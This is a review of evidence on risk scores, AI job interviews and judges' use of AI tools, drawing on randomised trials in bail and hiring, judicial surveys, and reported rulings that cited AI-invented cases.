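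In the real data, the judge alone was preferable to the PSA alone when a false positive was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. The threshold allows for chance variation and missing outcomes, so the true break-even point may be lower. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 100. The results for white defendants and for women were inconclusive at every ratio.

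Ben-Michael and colleagues summarise this by saying that the judge is preferable when the loss from a false positive is "about the same" as the loss from a false negative, or greater. That is generous to the judge, since 1.78 is well above 1. Under the threshold formula for bail decisions, someone with a loss ratio of 1.78 would require bail only from people with more than a 64 per cent risk of offending. Many people would think a new crime worse than a needless demand for $300, and they can't tell from the trial whether to prefer the judge. The results are clearer for people who worry most about defendants who stay in jail because they can't pay.

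The definition of a correct decision is also a problem. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if they pay the bail and offend anyway. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that a good decision depends on what the person would do under each option. They distinguish people who would not offend either way, people who would offend either way, people who would offend only without cash bail, and people who would offend only with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out these differences, because including them generally requires stronger assumptions.

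The omission probably matters in Dane County. If bail changes the behaviour of only 5 per cent of defendants, then most of the cash bail that counts as correct prevented nothing. Penalising that useless bail would favour the judge over the PSA, since the judge imposed less of it.

### When to show the score

A tool that doesn't help on average may still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore used the trial data to look for the combinations of PSA scores at which the judge made fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. They allowed only simple rules for when to show the judge the PSA. For example, a rule that showed it at one level of risk also had to show it at every higher level.

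The best rule of this kind is to show the judge the PSA only when the scores for a missed hearing and a new arrest are both relatively high and the violence flag is on. The flag applied to 303 of the 1,891 defendants, only some of whom the rule covers. Compared with never showing the PSA, the rule lowers the judge's error rate by 0.01, or one fewer mistake per 100 hearings. The real improvement may be smaller, since a rule chosen for doing well on one set of cases usually does a little worse on the next.

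A second rule, for when the judge should simply follow the PSA, leads to a similar result, with an even smaller gain of 0.004. For this rule, Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed the worst about the PSA wherever outcomes were missing, so the judge keeps the decision unless there is strong evidence for the tool. The advice not to follow the PSA in most cases therefore partly reflects a lack of evidence that it is better.

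The first rule would also be hard to use without changing its effects. In the trial, a missing score gave the judge no information about risk because scores were withheld at random. If the court withheld scores from all but the riskiest cases, a judge who knew the rule would take a missing score as a sign of lower risk, and might become more lenient even when the affidavit suggested otherwise. A court would need to test the rule itself in a second trial to find out whether the small gain remained.

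### Why other judges did worse than an algorithm

In a mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm that advised them. In Dane County the judge seems to have done better than the PSA, although both tools are points systems and the judges overrode them about equally often:

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Reportedly one | 62 |
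| Overrode lenient advice | 11% | 12% |
| Overrode harsh advice | 48% | 54% |
| Compared judge and tool at equal release rates | No | Yes |
| Treatment of missing outcomes | Range of possible values | Estimate from other judges' cases |

The most important difference between the studies is in release rates. Angelova and colleagues held them equal, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's actual recommendations, which required cash bail from about 11 more people in every 100 than the judge did.

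Suppose the judge and the PSA rank defendants equally well, but the PSA also requires bail from the next 11 people on the list. If 8 of them are harmless, the PSA makes 8 more false positives and 3 fewer false negatives than the judge, or 5 more mistakes overall. The PSA could even rank defendants better than the judge and still make more mistakes, because its threshold was stricter. The trial therefore shows what would happen if Dane County followed the PSA's recommendations as they stood. Angelova and colleagues' study is better evidence about whether judges or tools predict risk more accurately.

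The number of judges could also explain the difference, though less convincingly than the threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the judge", and Wang and Baiocchi say the trial had a single judge, but Griffin and colleagues mention more than one commissioner. If there was only one judge, that judge might be among the 10 per cent who do better than an algorithm. But if Dane County's judges were like those in the other city, a judge picked at random would have only a one in ten chance of being in that group.

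Dane County's judge also had more information. Lawyers for both sides spoke at the hearing in May 2018, while prosecutors almost never attended the short video hearings in the other city. The PSA would also have been easier to outperform if, as Griffin and colleagues suspect, it barely separated risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. The two studies are compatible, but together they don't establish how good a typical judge is.

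A second trial shows how much the results depend on the local court. Imai, Shin and colleagues tested the PSA in four Utah counties, in 9,855 first-arrest cases. Judges decided from written files without a live hearing, and their decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When they did not have the tool, they released 18 per cent of defendants without cash bail, although it would have recommended this for about two-thirds. When they had it, they released 24 per cent without cash bail.

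The PSA recommended something stricter than simple release for about 35 per cent of defendants in Utah, almost the same share as it recommended for cash bail in Dane County. It looked harsh compared with Dane County's judge but lenient compared with Utah's judges. In Utah, Imai and colleagues found that decisions made with the PSA became preferable across more of the values they tested as they treated cash bail as more harmful. Someone who strongly objects to needless bail could reasonably want Utah's judges to see the PSA but want Dane County's judge never to follow it automatically.

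### A judge who has seen the score before

A judge in this kind of trial sees the score at some hearings and not at others, often on the same day. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that seeing scores at some hearings doesn't influence the judge's decisions at the others. They tried to make this more plausible by using only first arrests, so that the judge would not remember a defendant's score from an earlier case. But the judge can still learn how the tool works. After a few hundred score sheets, a judge may well know that a pending charge adds several points, and use that knowledge at hearings without a score.

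If so, the trial would underestimate how much the tool helps. Suppose a judge who has never seen a score makes 30 mistakes in 100 hearings, and one who always has it makes 24. If a judge who sees scores at some hearings learns enough from them to make only 25 mistakes per 100 hearings without them, the trial would show an improvement of 1 instead of 6. The trial could also overestimate the benefit, because a judge who sees the sheet at every hearing may tire of it sooner than one who sees it at every second hearing. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no sign that one hearing affected the next, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the researchers acknowledged their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

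Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these changes directly. The immediate effect is what happens when someone gets the tool's advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change once they have had it for every earlier decision. Added together, these give the global effect, which is the difference between always having the tool and never having it:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

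For example, a tool might prevent 4 mistakes per 100 hearings at first, but the judge might then stop reading carefully and make 3 more, leaving a global effect of 1 mistake prevented. A court that knew only the global effect might abandon the tool, when it would do better to find a way to keep the judge reading carefully. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, the difference between someone who has just lost the tool after using it and someone who never had it. Measuring this effect would show whether using the tool makes judges worse at deciding alone.

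To separate these effects, researchers would randomly assign the tool to decision-makers instead of to cases. Some would always have it, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it at different times. This design needs many decision-makers, especially since results vary more between people than between hearings. A county with only a few commissioners could not run such a trial alone, but several courts could run one together, as could a firm with many recruiters.

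## Randomised trials in hiring: AI interviews, human decisions

The Dane County trial randomised whether the judge saw a risk score. Several recent hiring trials changed an earlier step. In a very large one, some applicants had a job interview with a recruiter and others with a voice agent (software that holds a spoken conversation), but recruiters made every hiring decision. In the terms of Sawyer's table, a machine collected some of the information, and people still combined it.

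### Seventy thousand applications

Jabarian and Henkel ran this trial from March to June 2025 with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. The entry-level customer-service jobs were in the Philippines and paid roughly $280 to $435 a month. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. A computer assigned about 60 per cent of these to the voice agent, 20 per cent to a recruiter, and the remaining 20 per cent to a choice between the two.

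The voice agent used a large language model to compose the questions and other programs to turn speech into text and text into speech. It worked from the recruiters' guide, which listed up to 14 topics such as commuting, shift work and career goals, and it could adapt its follow-up questions. Applicants heard at the start of the call that they were talking to an AI and that a recruiter would make the decision.

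After the interview, applicants took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then rated the interview from 1 to 3, using the recording and transcript, and decided whether to make an offer. Jabarian said in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025) that applicants in the AI group never spoke to a person before that decision.

These are the results for the two groups without a choice. The last two rows follow from the counts in the paper:

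| | Recruiter interviewed | Voice agent interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Job starts as a share of offers | 65% | 68% |
| Starters who stayed a month | 82% | 82% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 10 more offers, 10 more people starting work and 8 more still employed a month later. With so many applicants, chance is an unlikely explanation. In a survey after the trial, 61 per cent of the firm's recruiters expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality, and only 15 per cent expected them to lead to more offers.

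Recruiters made more offers, and a larger share of the people who received them passed the client's checks and turned up for training. The rise in offers alone could have meant that recruiters had become more lenient, but lenient offers would go to weaker applicants and lower that share.

The gain came from extra offers and more people turning up to start work. Among those who started, people interviewed by the AI agent were no more likely to stay for a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says AI interviews improved retention by 6 per cent among people who had started the job, but the paper's figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

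A month is also a short time to judge an employee, although the first month matters in an industry with very high turnover. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. This removes the worry that the agent favoured applicants who talk well to machines and serve customers badly, but it is not evidence that the agent found better workers.

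Jabarian and Henkel registered the trial in advance, and PSG had no part in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist after the study ended.

### Why consistent interviews might help

Suppose two equally suitable people apply for the same job. One recruiter asks the first applicant about night shifts, while another spends most of the call on the second applicant's degree. The applicants' files will differ because of the interviewers. This difference is noise, and it arises when recruiters collect the information, before anyone makes a decision.

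A simple model shows how much it could matter. Let *A* be the variance in interview results that comes from real differences between applicants, and *I* the variance that comes from differences between interviewers. The share of the variation that tells an employer something about the applicants is

*A* / (*A* + *I*).

If *A* and *I* are both 4, the share is 50 per cent. If a single agent conducts every interview and *I* falls to 1, the share rises to 80 per cent, even though the applicants are the same.

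A printed questionnaire would also reduce *I*, but it could not follow up when an applicant mentions a two-year gap in her work history. The agent followed a fixed structure but had room to respond to each person, which Jabarian and Henkel call "controlled variance". They expect the advantage to be largest where many workers repeat the same information-gathering task.

The transcripts fit this account. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Applicants also exchanged more turns with the AI agent than with recruiters, made fewer short noises of agreement and asked fewer questions. In the recruiters' interviews, applicants who exchanged more turns were more likely to get an offer, while those who made more of these noises or asked more questions were less likely to get one.

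Part of the gap in topics arises because recruiters ended about 25 per cent of their interviews early when the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to commute. Only about 7 per cent of the agent's interviews ended this way. Cutting short a call with someone who can't take the job loses little useful information. The shares of interviews that Jabarian and Henkel classed as comprehensive were much closer, at 42 per cent for the agent and 39 per cent for the recruiters.

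Ending interviews early also mixes gathering information with making decisions. A recruiter who hangs up on an applicant because of a long commute has rejected that person at a stage meant for gathering information.

The trial did not vary consistency separately, so the evidence that it was the cause is only correlational. Recruiters might have done as well as the agent if the firm had required them to cover every topic. Consistency also does not correct an error that the agent makes every time, such as misunderstanding a regional accent.

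The agent also had technical failures in 7 per cent of interviews, and 5 per cent ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI. The gains in the table already account for these problems, because Jabarian and Henkel compared everyone assigned to each group.

### Recruiters who had not met the applicant

Recruiters in the trial evaluated interviews they had conducted themselves, but they took no part in the agent's interviews before evaluating them. A recruiter who has just spent fifteen minutes on the phone with a nervous applicant may like her or be irritated with her, while one who reads the transcript the following week may feel neither. Some of the improvement might therefore come from separating the interviewer from the evaluator. To find out, the firm would have needed another group in which one recruiter conducted the interview and a different one made the decision.

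Recruiters also gave less weight to interviews conducted by the AI agent. At the centres where applicants came in person, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of an offer when recruiters had done the interview themselves, but only about 7 points when the agent had. After the agent's interviews, recruiters relied more on the English test.

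This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent collected better information, since better information should get more weight. Perhaps recruiters distrusted interviews they hadn't conducted, and would have made even better use of the agent if they had trusted it more. Or a rating based on someone else's interview may be less informative about an applicant, however many topics the interview covers.

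Their evaluations also took longer to arrive, because interviews done by the agent had to wait for a recruiter to review them. The agent reached applicants sooner, since it was available at any hour. But among applicants in the remote process who started work, the median time from first contact for an interview to the offer was 6.7 days with the agent and 2.6 days with a recruiter. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the agent and 19 with a recruiter, although this difference could be due to chance. These figures measure only waiting time, so they can't be used to tell whether recruiters studied each transcript or skimmed it.

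The savings are also uncertain. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a recruiter's interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages, and an AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. With a set-up cost of $10,000, a firm would break even after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest price and never at the highest. If wages were higher and a recruiter's interview cost $6.37, the firm would break even within 3,000 interviews even at the highest price. These estimates exclude the days that applicants spend waiting for a review.

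### Applicants who chose the agent

Of the applicants who could choose and did so, 78 per cent picked the agent. The options were not equal, which weakens this as evidence that applicants prefer AI interviews. The agent could often talk to them immediately. It also telephoned people who had not replied to the invitation, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, so some applicants were already talking to it when they chose. When a recruiter offered the choice in person at a recruitment centre, 69 per cent picked the agent.

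Applicants who chose the AI agent scored slightly lower on the tests than those who chose a recruiter. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in English, against 3.37, and 47.5 out of 100 in the analytical test, against 49.8. An employer who notices this pattern can treat the choice as information about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering a choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but leaves less experienced applicants worse off than if the firm had assigned them an interviewer.

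In a survey, applicants in the two groups given no choice of interviewer were about equally likely to recommend the firm, though they found the agent less natural. Among respondents, 3.3 per cent of those interviewed by the agent reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 per cent of those interviewed by recruiters. Only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and the figure for recruiters is based on about twenty complaints, so this difference needs to be confirmed in other studies.

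### Interview reports that contain grades

Recruiters in the Philippines had a recording and a transcript, but many commercial products also give recruiters an evaluation. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested one such product on micro1, an online recruitment platform, with real vacancies for technical jobs. Two of the paper's four authors have ties to micro1, which developed the software and keeps its grading method secret.

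The AI interview takes 30 to 40 minutes and includes a coding task. It produces a report that grades each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives an overall score out of 100. The report also includes a score from automated proctoring and links to the video and transcript. Recruiters usually look at the grades without following the link, so the software does part of the evaluation as well as collecting the information.

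In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates for four jobs completed the AI interview. They were then randomly assigned either to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who saw only the résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. The recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46 per cent passed this interview, compared with 29 per cent of those shortlisted without it, counting candidates who did not attend as failures.

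The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one junior programming job. One group went straight to a recruiter, while the other group first received an invitation to the AI interview. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted candidates | 140 | 70 |
| Increase in pass rate | 17.5 points | 20.0 points |
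| Standard error | 8.5 points | 11.8 points |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 1 to 34 points | −3 to 43 points |

The intervals are very wide because so few people reached the final interview. In the second experiment, the increase comes from 19 passes out of 35 instead of 12 out of 35. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics raises the estimates to 28.7 and 26.2 points and makes both statistically significant. The evidence suggests that the report helps, but the benefit could be small or very large.

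Other features of the design make the results less certain. In the first experiment, each recruiter worked either with the report or without it, so the better shortlists may partly come from better recruiters. In the second, recruiters with the AI interview chose from a group almost three times as large. Aka and colleagues estimate that the larger group alone could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points. The keyword score was also a weak comparison, because more than 35 people in each group had a perfect score and recruiters could not use it to tell them apart.

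There are still good reasons to expect some benefit. In the second experiment, the software graded about 21 per cent of the people who completed the AI interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed on their résumé. An independent programmer read 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the software in 96 per cent of cases about whether a candidate had shown any skill. In every disagreement, the programmer was stricter. This check supports the lowest grade, but it does not test the distinction between "Junior" and "Mid-level", which matters more for a shortlist.

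The report also seems most useful for candidates with little on their résumés. In the platform's past records, adding the report's grades to the other facts about junior candidates raised the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79. For other candidates, it rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Both experiments concerned junior technical jobs, so Aka and colleagues regard their results as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve. They measured success by a manager's verdict and have no data on job performance.

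Recruiters kept the formal power to choose throughout. In the second experiment they could shortlist anyone, but in practice they concentrated on candidates the platform had marked as having passed. The platform passed 287 of the 25,536 applicants in the AI group, all of whom had reached certain grades and had at least two years' experience. Recruiters can have examined few of the other 25,249, so by the working test for delegation, the platform's threshold decided the outcome for most of them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an automated filter followed by a human choice among the 287 who passed.

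### Who drops out

Three-quarters of the people micro1 invited to the AI interview never completed it, but this may have had nothing to do with AI. The interview took 40 minutes, while applicants in the other group only had to upload a résumé. A written test of the same length might have driven away just as many.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, came closer to separating the causes. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States in 2024 and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different next steps. Some had to record answers to set questions with nobody on the other end, which is called an asynchronous interview. Others received an invitation to a live online interview, and a third group faced no interview at this stage. The fall in the share who continued, compared with the third group, was:

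| Next step | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Live online interview | 17 | 20% |
| Asynchronous interview | 45 | 53% |

These figures imply that about 85 per cent continued with no interview, 68 per cent with a live one and 40 per cent with a recorded one. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure is rough. The much larger recorded group combines people whose answers would be graded by software with those whose answers would be graded by recruiters, so the 53 per cent fall measures the effect of a recorded interview, not the effect of being judged by AI.

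Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete an asynchronous (recorded) interview, and the format also deterred many of the best-qualified applicants. In a separate experiment with hypothetical jobs, people thought recorded interviews were less fair. They also thought employers invited more candidates to them, which made their own chances seem worse. An employer could address this second belief by telling applicants how many people it has invited.

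The voice agent in the Philippines did not deter applicants as much. It telephoned them and held a conversation of 10 to 20 minutes instead of just recording their answers. Few of these applicants were likely to have the job options of an experienced American programmer. The two-way conversation may be the reason, but the trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

An employer can still learn something from whether an applicant drops out. Aka and colleagues looked up some of micro1's applicants on LinkedIn five months later. Of those who had completed the AI interview and failed it, 21 per cent reported a new job, compared with 16 per cent of those who had never completed it. Both groups had been unsuccessful, so Aka and colleagues think people who finish the interview are searching harder for work. Résumé quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1 per cent of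 the variation in who dropped out.

The filter can't distinguish a half-hearted applicant from one who looks after a parent and doesn't have 40 minutes free, though an employer may welcome it for keeping the keenest applicants. It also takes up applicants' time. In the second experiment, those who completed the interview spent a total of about 4,170 hours on it, roughly 53 hours for each of the 78 or so that Aka and colleagues estimate recruiters saved.

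### Software that selects

In the experiments discussed so far, people made the final choice, even when grades or a threshold had narrowed their options. Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) instead tested a machine-learning model that selected candidates for interview from their résumés. According to Aka and colleagues, the model selected better than human reviewers and gave more interviews to candidates from nontraditional backgrounds. Jabarian and Henkel cite the experiment as evidence that letting an algorithm override people affects whether candidates accept jobs and how productive they are.

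Unlike the interview trials, Cowgill's experiment therefore provides direct evidence about delegation. It covers only one stage of hiring, because candidates the model chose still had to pass an interview to get a job. It is also several years old, and applicants now use language models to polish their résumés, which has probably made résumés less informative to both people and algorithms.

Avery and colleagues studied the next stage by comparing how professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool evaluated the same 1,019 interviews. A shortlist based on the tool's scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more applicants from underrepresented racial minorities. The tool's scores were also generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had a job a year later and how senior it was.

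The recruiters' scores showed three familiar weaknesses that the tool largely avoided. Their scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced the scores for every later one. Recruiters also bunched their scores together, which made applicants harder to tell apart.

This seriously challenges the assumption that a person should evaluate interviews. But the measure of success has a weakness, because it records whether some employer hired the applicant, not how well the applicant worked. Most Fortune 100 companies use this tool, so some applicants may have been hired because the same or similar software scored them highly elsewhere. The tool would then partly be predicting the effects of its own scores.

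### The comparison that the interview trials leave out

In Jabarian and Henkel's trial in the Philippines, and in both of Aka and colleagues' experiments, people made the decisions in every group. The results show that a machine can collect information that recruiters find useful. They don't show that recruiters should be the ones to use it, because there was no comparison group in which offers were decided another way. The Philippine trial is therefore good evidence for using AI interviews, but it provides no evidence for leaving the decisions to people.

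Jabarian and Henkel's explanation gives some reason to doubt the second half. If differences between interviewers add noise to the information, differences between the recruiters who evaluate it should also add noise to the decisions. The 61 recruiters with enough cases to compare varied considerably in how often they made offers, although some of this variation came from differences between locations and jobs.

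Recruiters who review an AI interview also have little private information, because everything they know about the applicant comes from a recording, a transcript and test scores that software can process too. That removes one of the main reasons for letting a judge or manager override a tool. Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas combine this kind of material better than experts do. Recruiters may still know things about the job that aren't in the file, such as a client's plan to change its shifts. The arguments for having a person accountable for a rejection don't depend on accuracy.

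A firm like PSG could test the question directly. It would give every applicant the AI interview and the test, then randomly split the applicants between a recruiter and a formula. Each would have to make the same number of offers, a condition that the comparison of the judge and the PSA in Dane County did not meet. The firm could then compare the total number of successful hires in each group, without guessing how rejected applicants would have performed.

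At the rates in the Philippine trial, recruiters who make 97 offers per 1,000 applicants end up with about 54 people still at work after a month. If a formula making the same number of offers ended up with 60, the recruiters' judgement would be losing the firm six workers per 1,000 applicants, whereas if it ended up with 48, their judgement would be adding six. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 23,000 applicants in each group, fewer in total than PSG randomly assigned in three months.

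## Surveys, interviews and reported errors

The randomised trials in court tested risk scores simple enough to add up by hand. Judges have since begun using language models to research the law, summarise files and draft rulings. Evidence about these uses comes mostly from what judges tell researchers and reporters, and from mistakes that lawyers happened to notice.

### What federal judges report

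Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed American federal judges in December 2025. They listed 1,738 serving bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and drew 502 at random, in proportion to the size of each group. Of these, 112 (22 per cent) replied. Linna calls this the first random-sample survey of federal judges' AI use that the team knows of (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

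More than 60 per cent of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. The most common tool was the AI research feature in the legal database Westlaw (38 per cent), followed by ChatGPT (29 per cent).

A random sample helps only if the people who reply resemble those who don't. The 60 per cent figure represents 69 judges. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used AI, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey's margin of error of about nine points covers only chance, not differences between judges who replied and those who didn't. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, or those who used it may have preferred not to say so. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to represent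 their colleagues.

The answers also depended on the question. Fifteen judges who had reported using a listed tool later ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including three who used one every week. Some may not have thought of a Westlaw search as AI. These are the tasks that the 110 judges who answered the later question reported, with the stage of the decision that each one touches:

| Task | Judges | Stage |
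|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | Collecting |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | Collecting or summarising |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | Usually after deciding |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% | Usually after deciding |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | Any stage before deciding |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | Deciding |

The last row represents two judges. The survey did not ask what sort of decision they meant, so they may have delegated rulings to a machine or just answered imprecisely.

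About 40 per cent of the judges said that their clerks or other staff used AI for legal research, but some wrote that they weren't sure whether their staff used it at all. A third permitted staff to use AI, 20 per cent formally prohibited it and 24 per cent had no official policy.

UNESCO ran a broader survey in 2023. According to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, more than 500 "judicial operators" (a category not limited to judges) from 96 countries responded. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports that 44 per cent of respondents had used AI tools for work, while only 9 per cent said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* lists searching for information as the most common use (43 per cent), followed by drafting documents (28 per cent). Only 6 per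 cent admitted to using AI output without verifying it, which is probably an underestimate because people know they are supposed to check.

The two surveys took place two years apart and covered different people and different documents, so the higher share for drafting does not mean that judges elsewhere rely on AI more than American judges do.

### What judges say about risk scores

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites a 2019 national survey in which 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79 per cent said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. Some judges therefore seem to follow advice they don't particularly agree with.

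Neither figure measures how much the tool influences anyone, because a judge can often agree with a score without having seen it, as the Dane County trial showed.

In Virginia, researchers could compare judges' answers with sentencing records. *Assessing Risk* describes a survey of 85 circuit judges, 53 per cent of those invited. A strong majority approved of considering the risk of reoffending when sentencing drug and property offenders, and said they "usually" considered the state's risk assessment. Yet in the records for 2016, only 42 per cent of low-risk offenders received the recommended alternative to state prison. The share varied by judge, from 7 to 85 per cent.

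Judges can consider a recommendation and still reject it, so the judges' answers and the records don't contradict each other. Many judges said they had nowhere to send people. Seventy per cent rated local treatment programmes as less than adequate, and another 5 per cent rated them as virtually non-existent. The researchers checked this explanation against data on local services and found that low-risk offenders had a 44 per cent chance of an alternative without jail in the areas with the fewest treatment resources and a 71 per cent chance in those with the most. These areas may differ in other ways, but the records fit the judges' explanation, which also means that some overrides in Virginia had little to do with the tool.

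Judges in Pennsylvania barely used their state's sentencing tool, a points system introduced in 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges about it. Only two consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did. The state sentencing commission's data showed no change in judges' behaviour either.

The tool gave judges very little information. After years of public criticism, the commission had stopped it from displaying the score. Judges saw the words "Additional Information" if the tool rated the defendant low-risk or high-risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" was meant to prompt them to order a background report, which might show that the defendant was a candidate for an alternative sentence. But judges already had habits about ordering reports, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful.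 Ordering one could also keep a low-risk defendant in jail for another 60 days or more.

Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One refused to believe that the county used the tool and called a supervising judge during the interview. Distrust of algorithms explains little of this, since a majority supported using risk assessment somewhere in the justice system. When a judge departs from the recommendation, court records don't show whether the judge disagreed with it or never noticed it.

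Pruss approached 86 judges. Those who agreed to talk probably knew more about the tool than most judges, so their neglect of it is more striking. Their views of themselves warrant more caution, because nine said that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them.

Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts. He found that they used risk scores selectively to justify harsher conditions, for example when they had heavy caseloads or feared public criticism. This supports the idea that a score can protect a judge from blame, although interviews can't show how many decisions that motive changed.

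### Chronologies, questions and drafts

*Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a *Washington Post* article by Wu, reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the Northwestern survey, usually begins preparing for a hearing by giving the court filings to an AI tool. The tool writes a chronology that would take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour. He says he also does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes".

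His uses touch different stages of a decision, and each leaves something different for him to check:

| Use | Stage | What he could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chronology of the case | Summarising | An event that the tool left out |
| Search of the evidence for statements that appear discriminatory | Collecting | A remark that is discriminatory only in context |
| Questions for the lawyers, or weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument | Between summarising and recommending | Weaknesses in the other side's argument |
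| Draft ruling, after he has decided | After deciding | A reason or citation that he did not choose |

Asking the tool for weaknesses could affect the result more than drafting with it, though drafting may look like the most alarming use. Rodriguez drafts with it only after reaching a decision, and in areas of law he knows well, but he asks about weaknesses earlier. A judge who asks only about the plaintiff's weaknesses may go into the hearing already inclined towards the defendant. Asking the same question about both sides would reduce that risk.

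Whether people use AI before or after doing their own research may also matter. In Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026), Justice Peter Lauwers refers to studies suggesting that people who turn to AI before trying to understand a problem understand it poorly and forget the answers, while those who use it to check their own research produce better work. A clerk in one of the chambers that Jaitley and colleagues surveyed finished a memo for her judge before asking an AI tool to write one on the same question. She found that 10 of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake, which her own research had put her in a good position to notice.

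Other courts are trying tools made for judges. In March 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a one-year pilot that lets its judges use software from the company Learned Hand for certain civil motions. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing it, told Wu that she asks it for the controlling authorities on a question of California law, which is a way of collecting information. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, described asking an AI tool whether the law supports a party's arguments. The answer comes close to a recommendation, because a motion may fail if the law does not support it.

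In Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, recalls using an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Legal tools usually link to their sources, but a link proves only that the case exists, and a judge has little time to read the case while the lawyers wait. According to Wu, Stanford University researchers found in 2024 that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main legal research companies, made mistakes in 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

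Judges who have tried AI often like it. According to Law Times, Justice Jill Presser reported that 84 per cent of the judges in a Quebec pilot found AI compatible with their role and 89 per cent wanted to keep using it. These judges had custom tools and extensive training. Their answers suggest the tools were convenient but do not show that the tools improved their work, because a judge who saved an hour but missed a relevant precedent might be just as satisfied.

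### Rulings that cited invented cases

In 2025 two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings with AI-generated errors. Wu reports that the errors included citations to nonexistent cases, false quotations and false descriptions of a plaintiff's allegations. The judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. In letters to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, both judges said the drafts had gone out without their chambers' usual review. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors and alerted the judges, who corrected the rulings.

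A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, made a similar mistake in a property dispute, but used the AI tool directly rather than through a junior colleague. The judge believed that the rulings it cited were real. One side challenged the order in the state's High Court, which accepted that the rulings did not exist but let the order stand because it thought the judge had applied the law correctly. An invented citation gives the losing side good reason to doubt a ruling, even when the result is right.

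In all three cases a judge was formally responsible for the ruling, but nobody checked the citations before it was issued. The American chambers had a review process, but the drafts bypassed it. In Andhra Pradesh, the person who needed to be suspicious of the tool had just relied on it. Unlike the people inside the court, the opposing lawyers had a motive to check the citations, because an error in the ruling might help their clients.

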